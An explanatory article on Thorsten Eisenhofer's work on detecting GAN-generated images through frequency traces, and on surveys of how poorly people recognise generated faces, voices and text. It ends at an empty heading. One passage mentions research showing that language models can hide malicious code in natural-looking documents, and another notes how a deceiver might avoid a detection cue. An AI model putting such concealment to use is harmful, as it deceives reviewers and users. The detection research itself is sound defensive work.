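# Thorsten Eisenhofer's research on detecting deepfake images and on how well people recognise generated media

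## Background: generated media and the two studies

Thorsten Eisenhofer is a computer-security researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany. He co-authored two studies of generated media, meaning images, speech, text or video that a machine-learning model produces. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) found that images from one family of generators have regular traces in their frequency spectrum, strong enough for a very simple program to identify the images. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2024) had about 3,000 people in the USA, Germany and China judge whether images, voice recordings and news texts were generated, and most did little better than guessing.

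The team presented the frequency study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2020 and the survey at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Participants had answered the survey questions between June and September 2022.

A deepfake is generated or altered media realistic enough to pass as genuine. In the 2020 paper, the word applies more loosely to any realistic image from the generators studied, whether or not it is meant to deceive. Many deepfakes are harmless, such as the clips that put Jim Carrey into *The Shining*. In the survey paper, Frank and colleagues list harmful cases, including a $243,000 fraud against a British company, in which the caller imitated its chief executive's voice, and a fake video of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his forces to surrender.

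Merely suspecting that a video is fake can also do damage. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, fell ill and disappeared from public view for months. When the government released a video of him, critics immediately called it a deepfake. Nobody confirmed that it was, but a week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as one of their reasons. The 2020 paper opens with this case to argue for automatic detection.

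### Four kinds of generator

The generators in the two studies and in the later detection research fall into four kinds. All are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training gradually changes these values until the network's output resembles the examples in a large collection of real images, recordings or texts.

A **generative adversarial network**, or GAN, pairs two networks. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes in an image, which may be real or may come from the generator, and puts out a probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator so that these probabilities become more accurate, and adjusts the generator so that they become less accurate. In its original form the objective that the two networks share is

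$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* is a real image, *z* is the list of random numbers, *G(z)* is the image the generator makes from *z*, and *D* is the discriminator's probability. The expression is large when the discriminator gives real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. It shrinks as the generated images come to resemble the real ones.

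The list of random numbers is far smaller than the finished picture, so the generator has to enlarge a small grid of values several times, filling in the missing points at each step. This process is called upsampling, and the 2020 paper traces the frequency patterns to it. The best-known GANs belong to the StyleGAN series, which, according to Frank and colleagues, produced the first photorealistic portraits of human faces. The frequency study relied heavily on images from the original StyleGAN, and survey participants saw faces from its successor, StyleGAN2.

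**Diffusion models** have since taken over much of image generation. To train one, engineers add random noise to real images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and adjust a network until it can estimate the noise in each. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at every step until a picture remains. A written prompt can steer each step. Latent diffusion models, such as the well-known Stable Diffusion, work in a smaller, compressed space and then decode the result into a full-size image. Neither of the two studies included diffusion images, which limits how far their image results apply to current generators. *PRADA* (Damm, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect images from newer, autoregressive generators, which build a picture on the same principle that language models use to build text. Jonas Ricker and Asja Fischer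 worked on both *PRADA* and the survey.

A **text-to-speech system** turns text into speech, usually with two networks in sequence. The acoustic model converts the text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The vocoder converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. For the survey, the team used Tacotron 2 as the acoustic model and HiFi-GAN as the vocoder, with versions trained separately for English, German and Chinese, so the quality of each voice depends partly on the recordings available in that language.

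**Large language models** generate text one small piece at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece based on the text so far, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Nearly all of these models use the Transformer, a network design in which the calculation for each word can draw on any of the words before it. The survey team used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They gave it two complete news articles as examples, then only the headline and summary of a third, and had it write the body.

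### Detection by programs and detection by people

Whether a program can detect generated media is a poor guide to whether an unaided person can, and vice versa. A program works on the exact value of every pixel, so it can add up thousands of deviations that are each too small for a person to see. But a person reading a generated news story may notice that it contradicts a recent event, which a program looking only for statistical traces would miss.

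Software can be much better than people at telling StyleGAN portraits from photographs. The website *whichfaceisreal.com* shows visitors two portraits, a photograph from a public collection and an image generated by StyleGAN, and asks them to choose the real one. Players' accuracy reportedly peaked at around 75%. In 2020, Frank and colleagues reached 100% on images from the same two sources with a linear classifier, which is about the simplest kind. It multiplies each frequency value of the image by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is above a threshold.

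The difference matters because the two kinds of detection are available in different situations. A social network can run a detector on every upload, but someone who answers the phone and hears what sounds like a relative in trouble generally doesn't have one.

Programs can also attempt source identification, or deciding which generator, if any, made an image. This would help an investigator who wants to link many fake profiles to one operation. The 2020 paper includes an experiment on source identification, while the survey asked people only whether an item came from a human or a machine.

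### Accuracy and chance

Both studies report accuracy, the share of items that a program or a person classifies correctly. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. This chance level is 50% when half the items are real and half are generated. The source-identification experiment had five classes of equal size (real photographs and the output of four different GANs), so its chance level was 20%. One of the cruder methods in that experiment, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images, scored 29% on raw pixels from a collection of celebrity portraits. That is poor but better than guessing among five classes, although it would be worse than guessing between two.

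Accuracy also depends on the mix of real and generated items. If 99 out of every 100 images on a website are real, a program that labels every image "real" is 99% accurate but detects no fakes. The teams avoided this problem by using equal numbers from each class. Each survey participant received 15 human-made and 15 machine-made recordings or texts, or 16 images of each kind.

With such an even split, accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of real items that someone calls real and the share of generated items that someone calls generated. A trusting participant who cannot tell the items apart might answer "human-made" four times out of five. They would get 80% of the real items right and 20% of the generated ones, for an average of 50%. A suspicious participant who cannot tell them apart would also average 50%. Such a tendency to favour one answer is called a response bias, and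 detecting it requires looking at the two rates separately, as Frank and colleagues do in the survey.

With only 30 items, luck also affects individual scores. Someone who guesses every time will get 15 right on average, but about one guesser in five will score below 40% or above 60%. A single participant's score is therefore weak evidence of skill or lack of skill. The averages are much less affected by luck because each combination of country and media type had roughly 300 participants.

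Two tests with the same 50% chance level can also differ in difficulty. Visitors to *whichfaceisreal.com* know that exactly one of the two pictures is real and can compare them. The survey participants rated each item separately, without being told how many were generated. This may explain some of the gap between the website's 75% and the survey's result for images, which was slightly below 50%. The different generator and group of people may also explain some of it.

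A classifier with enough parameters can score perfectly on its training images by fitting the peculiarities of each one, without learning anything that holds for new images. Researchers therefore set some images aside and use them only for the final test. In the 2020 experiment on faces, Frank and colleagues took 16,000 photographs and 16,000 StyleGAN images. From each set, they used 10,000 to train the classifier, 1,000 to choose its settings and 5,000 to test it. The 100% figure is the accuracy on the 10,000 test images from both sets.

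The test images were new, but they came from the same StyleGAN as the training images, so the test does not show how well a detector handles images from other generators. Outside the test, an image may come from a generator that did not exist when the detector was built, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, report that existing detectors often do badly on such images. An accuracy figure alone does not show whether a detector was tested on images from a familiar generator or an unfamiliar one.

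### Eisenhofer's part in the work

Eisenhofer did his doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum, where he belonged to CASA, a large research cluster on computer security. He finished in 2023 with a thesis titled *Security of machine learning systems*. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at BIFOLD, a Berlin institute for machine learning and data management, and at TU Berlin. He is now tenure-track faculty at CISPA, where he heads a research group.

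Joel Frank, of Ruhr University Bochum, is first author of both papers on generated media. Eisenhofer is second of six authors on the frequency study, all of whom worked at Bochum, and fifth of eight on the survey, which lists his affiliation as TU Berlin. Lea Schönherr, Asja Fischer and Thorsten Holz also worked on both. Computer scientists usually list the main contributors first, so the order suggests that Eisenhofer contributed more to the frequency study than to the survey, though it is only a rough guide.

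The two papers are something of a sideline for Eisenhofer. His page on the bibliography site dblp lists seventeen conference papers up to February 2026. Two are about generated media, while nine or ten, depending on how one counts, are about attacks on machine-learning systems or defences against them. Several of the early ones deal with speech recognition. *Imperio* (2020), for example, is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that a model produces the wrong output. Its examples are sounds that still work when a loudspeaker plays them across a room. Later papers apply the same approach to weather forecasting and to the software that assigns reviewers to scientific papers. The rest range from drone security to password protocols.

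The frequency study clearly fits with the rest of his research, because deciding whether an image is fake is a classification problem in which an opponent has every reason to evade the classifier. The survey differs from his other work in using questionnaires and psychological scales. In a 2026 paper that BIFOLD describes, Eisenhofer and four co-authors return to deceptive machine-made text, from the attacker's side, and demonstrate that language models can hide malicious code in documents that look entirely natural to a human reader. Because these documents are so hard to detect, they favour closer control over who may contribute to a software project.

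That preference fits the outlook Eisenhofer described in a March 2026 interview with CISPA, *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*. He told Theobald (2026) that security researchers often examine a model's weaknesses in isolation, although the model is one part of a larger system and "that system is what attackers target." His example was malware detection. Many papers assume that an attacker fully controls the numbers that go into the model, but a real attacker has to write a working program, which other software then translates into those numbers. An attack that works when the numbers are changed directly may therefore fail with a real program, and the translation step may have weaknesses of its own. He also said that nobody can make large language models completely reliable, so designers should build the surrounding system to limit the damage from a successful attack.

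In the interview, Eisenhofer discussed malware detectors and language models inside everyday software, but not deepfakes. An image detector on a social network is also one part of a larger system. Earlier steps shrink and compress each upload, and people decide what to do about the detector's warnings. Applying his remarks to such a detector is an inference.

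## How well people recognise generated images, speech and text

Frank and colleagues designed their survey to measure how well people recognise generated media without a detector or other help. They preregistered it, publishing the design, sampling plan and intended analysis before collecting answers. Preregistration makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most striking. The team dropped one planned analysis, a regression on the raw ratings, for lack of space.

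### Design of the survey

The market-research company Kantar recruited 3,002 people, about 1,000 in each country, for an online questionnaire. The software randomly assigned each person to images, audio or text and showed the items in random order. Participants rated every item on a scale from -3 (definitely non-human) to +3 (definitely human), with 0 for unsure. They knew the set contained both human-made and machine-made items, but not that the split was even. Afterwards they filled in standard questionnaires on trust, media literacy, political values and thinking style, and took a short reasoning test.

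Before the analysis, the team removed people who had finished unusually quickly or slowly and people who had given every item the same rating. This left 2,609 participants: 822 in the USA, 875 in Germany and 912 in China. Because the team also removed anyone who had rated every item "definitely human", the published figures may slightly understate how readily people judge media to be human-made.

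The faces came from a collection that Nightingale and Farid had made with StyleGAN2. They had checked by hand that the generated faces had even backgrounds and no obvious flaws. To match each one with a similar photograph, they had used a neural network to find the closest candidates among 70,000 and then chosen by eye. Frank and colleagues took 16 of these pairs, balanced by gender and ethnicity.

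For the texts, the researchers collected business, national and international news from NPR in the USA, Tagesschau in Germany and China Central Television, and had GPT-3 write its own versions of about 90 to 100 words (130 to 140 characters in Chinese). For the audio, they used Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN to generate 15 sentences in each language, and took the human clips from the recordings used to train those models.

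Screening the faces by hand is realistic, since a fraudster would also discard the bad ones. But the audio clips were chosen at random, which makes it hard to compare the media. Audio was the least convincing, though the team had predicted that text would be the least convincing and images the most. They suggest that speech generation was the harder task, because the speech models had to speak a fixed sentence with believable pitch and rhythm, while GPT-3 could continue a news story in many equally good ways. GPT-3 was also a far larger model.

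### Accuracy by country and medium

| Medium | Country | Real items rated human-made | Generated items rated human-made | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | USA | 74.23% | 77.70% | 48.58% |
| Images | Germany | 70.86% | 78.64% | 45.90% |
| Images | China | 61.14% | 61.17% | 49.93% |
| Audio | USA | 73.67% | 72.20% | 50.57% |
| Audio | Germany | 76.91% | 58.93% | 59.15% |
| Audio | China | 58.14% | 54.93% | 51.73% |
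| Text | USA | 72.70% | 70.28% | 51.50% |
| Text | Germany | 67.52% | 59.27% | 54.48% |
| Text | China | 67.88% | 62.75% | 52.45% |

Eight of the nine accuracy figures are within five percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The exception is German audio, where accuracy was higher, most likely because the German voice was worse. The team thought the German clips sounded noisier and more "robotic" than the English and Chinese ones, but they call this evidence anecdotal and say they cannot determine the cause from their data. A fault in the questionnaire is unlikely, because German participants who saw images or texts answered almost identical questions and showed no such advantage.

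German audio was also the only condition in which age clearly mattered. In the team's statistical model, the youngest German listeners had about a 69% chance of answering correctly, and the oldest about 51%. For most other combinations of country and medium, age and education made hardly any difference. Frank and colleagues infer that such differences appear only when fakes still have audible or visible flaws, since people who are guessing all score about the same.

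The amount of training data in a language had less effect than one might expect on how well readers recognised generated text. Chinese made up 0.16% of the documents in GPT-3's original training set and English 93.69%, but Chinese readers were only about one percentage point more accurate than American readers.

### Poor discrimination and response bias

In every row of the table, participants rated more than half of the generated items as human-made. The accuracy column alone does not show this strong response bias.

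The American participants who saw faces are a good example. They rated 74.23% of the photographs as human-made and were therefore right about 74.23% of them. They also rated 77.70% of the generated faces as human-made, which means that they were right about only 22.30% of those. With the even split, their accuracy is roughly the average of the two rates:

$$\frac{74.23 + 22.30}{2} \approx 48.3$$

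This is close to the reported 48.58%. The American participants accepted about three quarters of all the faces as real, whether they were or not, so the 74% does not show that they were good at recognising genuine photographs.

Psychologists often separate the ability to discriminate from the bias with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of real items that people call real, *F* is the share of generated items that they call real, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who calls real and generated items "real" equally often has a *d′* of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The percentages in the table give a *d′* of about 0.5 for German audio and, for faces, 0 for Chinese participants and -0.1 for Americans.

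A negative value means that the generated items looked more human than the real ones. This was clearest among the Germans who saw faces. Nearly 300 people guessing at random would almost never average as low as 45.90%, so these participants must have been responding to some difference between the real and generated faces but misinterpreting it.

Participants from different countries can have different biases but almost the same accuracy. American participants correctly classified 73.67% of the human audio clips and 27.80% of the generated ones, an average of 50.7%. Chinese participants correctly classified 58.14% and 45.07%, an average of 51.6%. The American listeners would therefore miss more fraudulent calls than the Chinese listeners but wrongly suspect fewer genuine ones. Frank and colleagues found similar opposing differences between several pairs of countries.

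### Trust, reflection and familiarity with deepfakes

To find out which kinds of people do better, the team used regression to estimate the chance of a correct answer separately for real and generated items, entering one personal trait at a time. Three traits were clearly associated with the answers for all three media.

People with more *generalized trust*, or trust in others at large, were better at recognising human-made items and worse at recognising machine-made ones. The effect is small. For faces, a trust score one standard deviation above the average corresponds to accuracy roughly two percentage points higher on photographs and two points lower on generated images.

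*Cognitive reflection* had the opposite association. The usual test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Participants who resisted such answers recognised more of the generated items but also mistook more of the genuine ones for generated. For images, the estimated loss in accuracy on real faces was slightly larger than the gain on generated ones.

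Participants rated their own familiarity with deepfakes on a single question. Those who reported more familiarity were more suspicious of images and texts, but they were also more likely to accept a voice as human. The team offers no specific explanation for this difference.

Trust and reflection each helped with one class of item and hurt by a similar amount with the other, so they mainly shifted response bias and added little skill. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported a compatible result in *Is this real?*, using a measure that response bias does not affect. They asked 2,203 American undergraduates to rate 200 faces each and calculated how often a student rated a randomly chosen photograph as more real than a randomly chosen StyleGAN2 face. The students averaged 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50, and neither cognitive reflection nor digital literacy predicted who did better.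 In a second experiment, 1,901 students judged short videos, many of them with swapped faces, and averaged 0.67. Reflection helped slightly in that experiment, possibly because careful thinking helps only when there are flaws to find.

### How representative the survey is, and whether the media are indistinguishable

The survey paper's title calls the study representative, meaning that its sample has the same mix of people as the population. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some of their quotas, especially in China. Only 23 of the Chinese participants in the analysis, or 2.5%, were 65 or older, compared with 26% in the USA and in Germany. Those 23 were spread over three media, which is far too few to draw conclusions about older people in China. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were in the highest education group. Frank and colleagues argue that people who spend time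 online are the most likely to encounter generated media anyway. The missed quotas probably changed the averages little, since age and education hardly mattered outside German audio.

The paper's other main claim is that generated media have become indistinguishable from real media, and the team calls for regulation on that basis. The data support this claim for the items in the survey. But everyone who saw faces judged the same 16 generated ones, and a larger number of participants doesn't make those faces more typical of what StyleGAN2 produces. The students in Pehlivanoglu's experiment saw faces drawn from a pool of 300 photographs and 300 generated images. They recognised 67% of the real faces and 31% of the generated ones, for an overall accuracy of 49%. These results are similar to the American figures, which suggests that the survey's result for StyleGAN2 faces was not due to the choice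 of faces.

A more serious limit is that participants judged isolated faces, sentences and short articles without context, whereas someone who receives a suspicious message can ask who sent it and whether the story makes sense. But the participants knew that some items were fake and were looking for them, so Frank and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in daily life. Most later listening tests also lack context, since they typically use short clips of neutral or scripted sentences, according to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026).

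The even split between real and generated items may matter less. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. Varying the share of fabricated speeches did not significantly change how well participants told them from real ones.

All the generators date from 2022 or earlier. The team writes that its conclusions have "an expiration date", because diffusion models were already replacing GANs while the survey was running.

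### Faces from newer generators

It would be natural to expect that people now do even worse. For faces, the studies of 2025 and 2026 show something less simple.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, compared five generators in an experiment with 524 people. Thorsten Holz, who co-wrote the three-country survey, also worked on this study. Each participant saw real photographs mixed with images from only one generator. Images from the newest systems were among the easiest to recognise. Before participants had any training, their accuracy on single images was about 57% for StyleGAN2, 65% for StyleGAN3, 72% for GRAM-HD (a later GAN), 78% for the image generator in GPT-5 and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

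Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. More than half of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 portraits they inspected had an overly perfect, idealised look, which a viewer notices at a glance. StyleGAN images tend to have small local errors, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges with the skin. The comparison photographs may also have contributed, because they were ordinary snapshots from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a polished portrait stands out among them. Someone who wanted to deceive viewers could try to avoid this contrast by asking the generator for a snapshot.

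Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tried to make the comparison harder by using ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to generate counterparts of real portraits. Their 1,664 volunteers still averaged 85.2% accuracy. However, only a third of the image pool was real, so if each person's 20 trials had the same mix, answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The volunteers also chose to take a public online test, and people who enjoy such tests may be better at them.

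In this experiment, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and about 0.2 on computers. Guo and colleagues likewise found that people aged 18 to 24 did best, especially with generators whose output was easier to recognise. Both results fit the inference from German audio that differences between people appear when fakes have flaws that some people can notice.

Newer generated images are not always easier to recognise, however. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested people on carefully selected StyleGAN3 faces. Without training, ordinary participants recognised only about 30% of them as generated, and their *d′* was close to -0.5, well below that of the Americans in the survey. Gray and colleagues call such results "AI hyperrealism". One explanation they cite is that GANs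 produce unusually average faces, which seem familiar and therefore real. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people classified StyleGAN3 images with 65% accuracy. Results for the same generator can thus differ widely depending on which images the researchers choose.

In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average of 56.1%, which is above chance. Results differed widely between the studies, which makes a single average hard to interpret. The newest generator in the experiments described here dates from August 2025, so they don't show how well people recognise images from the models of late 2026.

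### Cloned voices

The survey's synthetic voices read out sentences but did not imitate anyone the listener knew. Fraudsters now use voice cloning, which copies a particular person's voice from a short recording.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' commercial service. They asked 300 listeners whether single clips were real or generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, an average of 64%. They did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech. A separate group of 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, they said "same person" about 80% of the time. Nobody had told this group that some of the voices might be artificial, which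 made the test closer to answering a phone call.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. Their 50 listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, which gave a *d′* of 0.10. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away cues that helped the listeners in Barrington's experiment.

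Another 50 people heard the same human recordings mixed with generic artificial voices, which were less convincing than the clones. They called 81% of the human voices human. Because the recordings were the same, the 19-point difference must come from the artificial voices they were mixed with or from differences between the two groups of listeners. Lavan and colleagues favour the first explanation. If they are right, the share of items people accept as human in any such survey depends partly on the other items in it.

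Voice clones resemble their speakers more closely in some studies than in others. In *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered 41% of the time that they were hearing two different people. That is about twice the rate in Barrington's experiment. The two experiments used different cloning software and different speakers, and some *VIPBench* listeners may already have known the famous voices.

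Language itself probably makes little difference. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues in which Mandarin and English fakes were equally easy to detect. This is another reason to attribute the German exception to the quality of the recordings.

### Text

The later evidence on text is thinner. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and estimated accuracy for text at 52.00%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 66%. The estimate is close to the survey's three figures, but the interval is wide and the literature search ended in October 2024. Language models have improved much since GPT-3, so short news texts are probably no easier to recognise now, although the results for faces suggest that a more capable model does not always produce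 more convincing fakes.

### Training and experience

Training can help, but how much depends on what people learn to look for. Diel and colleagues put accuracy at 65.14% in experiments that used feedback, software assistance or other aids. Stockner and colleagues put it at 62.2% for faces alone. In their review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes describe the results of such efforts as mixed.

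Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes showing people typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave them ten practice faces with feedback. With training, ordinary participants caught 51% of the generated faces, compared with 31% without it. Much of this gain came from trained people being more willing to call any face fake. Their *d′* rose only from about -0.5 to about 0, which is the level of guessing. "Super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, caught 64% with training and 41% without, and reached a *d′* of 0.74.

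Guo and colleagues obtained better results by teaching the flaws of one generator, with a one- to three-minute video and five practice questions. Accuracy on single GPT-5 images rose from 82.0% to 93.9%, and on StyleGAN2 images from 58.0% to 68.4%. A more general course on the flaws of all five generators barely changed accuracy on GPT-5 images. For Stable Diffusion it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, because participants began to mistake real photographs for generated ones. After five months, the 342 people who returned showed no significant decline. Training on one generator is hard to apply in practice, because someone looking at a suspicious profile picture seldom knows which generator might have made it.

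Cloned voices may be harder to learn to recognise than generated faces. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, had 30 Mandarin speakers listen to labelled human and cloned voices for about 12 minutes. Their judgements barely improved, although their brain activity began to differ between the two kinds of speech. The listeners were told only which voices were human and which were cloned, whereas the successful courses on faces taught people which features to look for.

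## The traces that GANs leave in an image's frequencies

Participants in the survey could hardly tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs. Two years earlier, Frank and colleagues had found regular patterns in GAN images that people rarely notice but that stand out when an image is represented by its frequencies instead of its pixels.

### Describing an image by frequencies

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A program can describe the same image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, gradual ones to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. The finer the pattern, the higher its frequency. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. JPEG compression uses it too. For an image that is *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, the formula is

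$$D(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{W-1} \sum_{y=0}^{H-1} I(x,y)\; c_W(x,u)\; c_H(y,v), \qquad c_N(n,k) = \frac{w(k)}{\sqrt{N}} \cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2N}$$

Here *I(x,y)* is the brightness of a pixel, and *u* and *v* are the numbers of half-waves that fit across the image in each direction. The function $c_N(n,k)$ is the height, at pixel *n*, of a wave with *k* half-waves along a side of *N* pixels. Its weight *w* is 1 when *k* is 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ otherwise. These weights make the transform orthonormal, so the squares of its results, called coefficients, add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. A program can recover the exact image from the coefficients.

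For example, a row of four pixels with the smoothly rising values 10, 12, 14, 16 has the coefficients 26, -4.5, 0 and -0.3, in order of increasing frequency. The alternating row 10, 16, 10, 16 has the coefficients 26, -2.3, 0 and -5.5. The first coefficient is the same because both rows have the same average brightness, but the alternating row has most of its variation at the highest frequency.

Photographs mostly resemble the smooth row. Neighbouring pixels in a sky, a cheek or a wall have similar values, and only edges and fine textures need high frequencies. In natural images, the average power (the squared strength of a pattern) falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a pattern twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. Because photographs have so little power at high frequencies, even a weak regular pattern stands out there.

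### The grid in the average spectra

Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images at a time and plotted the results as heatmaps on a logarithmic scale. Averaging evens out differences in the pictures' content, but a trace of the generator remains because it recurs at the same frequencies.

For photographs of faces, the heatmap faded evenly from low to high frequencies. For StyleGAN faces, the values were generally higher, especially at the highest frequencies, and a grid-like pattern ran through the whole spectrum.

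To check whether this was a fault of one particular StyleGAN, the team looked at dog pictures from a 2019 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each participant had submitted 10,000 generated images, and the team chose top-ten entries that used four designs, BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN. The spectra of these images also contained grids. StyleGAN's spectrum was the closest to that of real dog photographs, but it still had high values along two edges of the heatmap. With only one trained network for each design, the comparison doesn't show how much the pattern varies between networks of the same design.

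The grid is stronger for some generators than for others. In an independent study of the same problem, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found periodic dots or lines in the average spectra of images from most generators, but relatively few for BigGAN and ProGAN. They used different training pictures and a different transform, so their plots are not directly comparable with those of Frank and colleagues.

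### How enlarging an image copies its spectrum

Frank and colleagues suspected that the traces come from upsampling, in which the generator repeatedly doubles the width and height of a small grid. Earlier research had linked upsampling to visible chequerboard patterns. The designers of ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN had switched to smoother upsampling methods, which removed the visible patterns but not the frequency traces.

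A short proof by Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, explains how a trace can arise. Take a row of *N* values *x(n)* and double its length by inserting a zero after each value. The proof uses the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT. For the longer row, the transform is

$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

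The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the result is the same expression as for the original row, which repeats whenever *k* increases by *N*. Since the longer row has 2*N* coefficients, its spectrum contains the original spectrum twice. One copy fills the lower half of the frequency range, where it belongs, and its mirror image fills the upper half. A coarse pattern in the small grid therefore also appears as a very fine pattern in the large one.

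The generator then fills the gaps with a smoothing filter, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour upsampling, copies each pixel into the gap beside it, which is mathematically the same as inserting zeros and applying the filter [1,1]. StyleGAN's standard method, bilinear upsampling, applies the filter [1,2,1] after copying. Frank and colleagues also tried a heavier filter, [1,4,6,4,1], which they call binomial.

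All three methods weaken the unwanted copy, but none removes it completely. To illustrate this with a calculation that is not from the paper, let *f* be a frequency as a fraction of the highest possible frequency. Copying pixels leaves a share cos(π*f*/2) of a pattern's strength. Adding the [1,2,1] filter multiplies that share by cos²(π*f*/2), and using the [1,4,6,4,1] filter instead multiplies it by cos⁴(π*f*/2). At three quarters of the highest frequency, copying alone leaves 38% of the pattern's strength, copying plus [1,2,1] leaves 5.6%, and copying plus [1,4,6,4,1] leaves 0.8%.

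Heavier smoothing also weakens legitimate patterns in the image. The copy at three quarters of the highest frequency comes from a legitimate pattern at one quarter, which keeps 92% of its strength after copying alone, 79% with [1,2,1] and 67% with [1,4,6,4,1]. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing too much at high frequencies makes the image blurry, which also reveals that it was generated.

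In a real generator, layers with learned filters follow each enlargement and can strengthen or weaken any frequency, so the calculation cannot predict the spectrum of a finished image. Frank and colleagues therefore trained StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms three times, once with each upsampling method. Heavier filters produced smoother average spectra. The binomial filter removed much of the grid but left weaker traces scattered across the spectrum.

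### Detection with a linear classifier

A linear classifier trained on DCT coefficients identified every StyleGAN face in the test. The same kind of classifier reached only 75.78% accuracy when trained on pixels.

This gain must come from the steps after the DCT, when the team took logarithms and scaled every frequency to the same average and spread. The DCT alone cannot explain it, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear classifier on pixels can already reproduce any weighted sum of coefficients. If a trace adds 5 to a coefficient in one image and subtracts 5 in another, the two cancel out in a plain weighted sum, but the logarithm of the coefficient's size can be high in both images.

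The perfect score applies to one trained StyleGAN and one collection of photographs. A classifier can use any consistent difference between two collections, whether or not upsampling caused it. To see which frequencies mattered, the team trained another linear classifier with a method that pushes unimportant weights to zero. This classifier relied mainly on high frequencies, which is consistent with the upsampling explanation but doesn't prove it.

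The three StyleGANs trained on bedrooms provide a more direct test:

| Upsampling method | Accuracy on pixels | Accuracy on DCT coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.77% | 98.24% |
| Bilinear | 62.13% | 85.96% |
| Binomial | 52.64% | 84.20% |

Accuracy falls as the smoothing gets heavier, as expected if upsampling causes the traces. A linear classifier can barely detect the binomial images from their pixels. But on DCT coefficients, accuracy drops by less than two points from bilinear to binomial, even though the copy becomes seven times weaker in the calculation above. This surprised Frank and colleagues, who examined which frequencies the classifier used for the binomial images and again found a grid.

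A linear classifier did not reach 100% accuracy on any of the three versions. The team attributes this to the smaller images, which were 256 pixels wide instead of 1,024 and so had to be enlarged fewer times. A small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across a grid of values, still separated real from generated images perfectly for all three versions. The team trained only one StyleGAN per method, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the small gap between bilinear and binomial.

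### How far upsampling explains the traces

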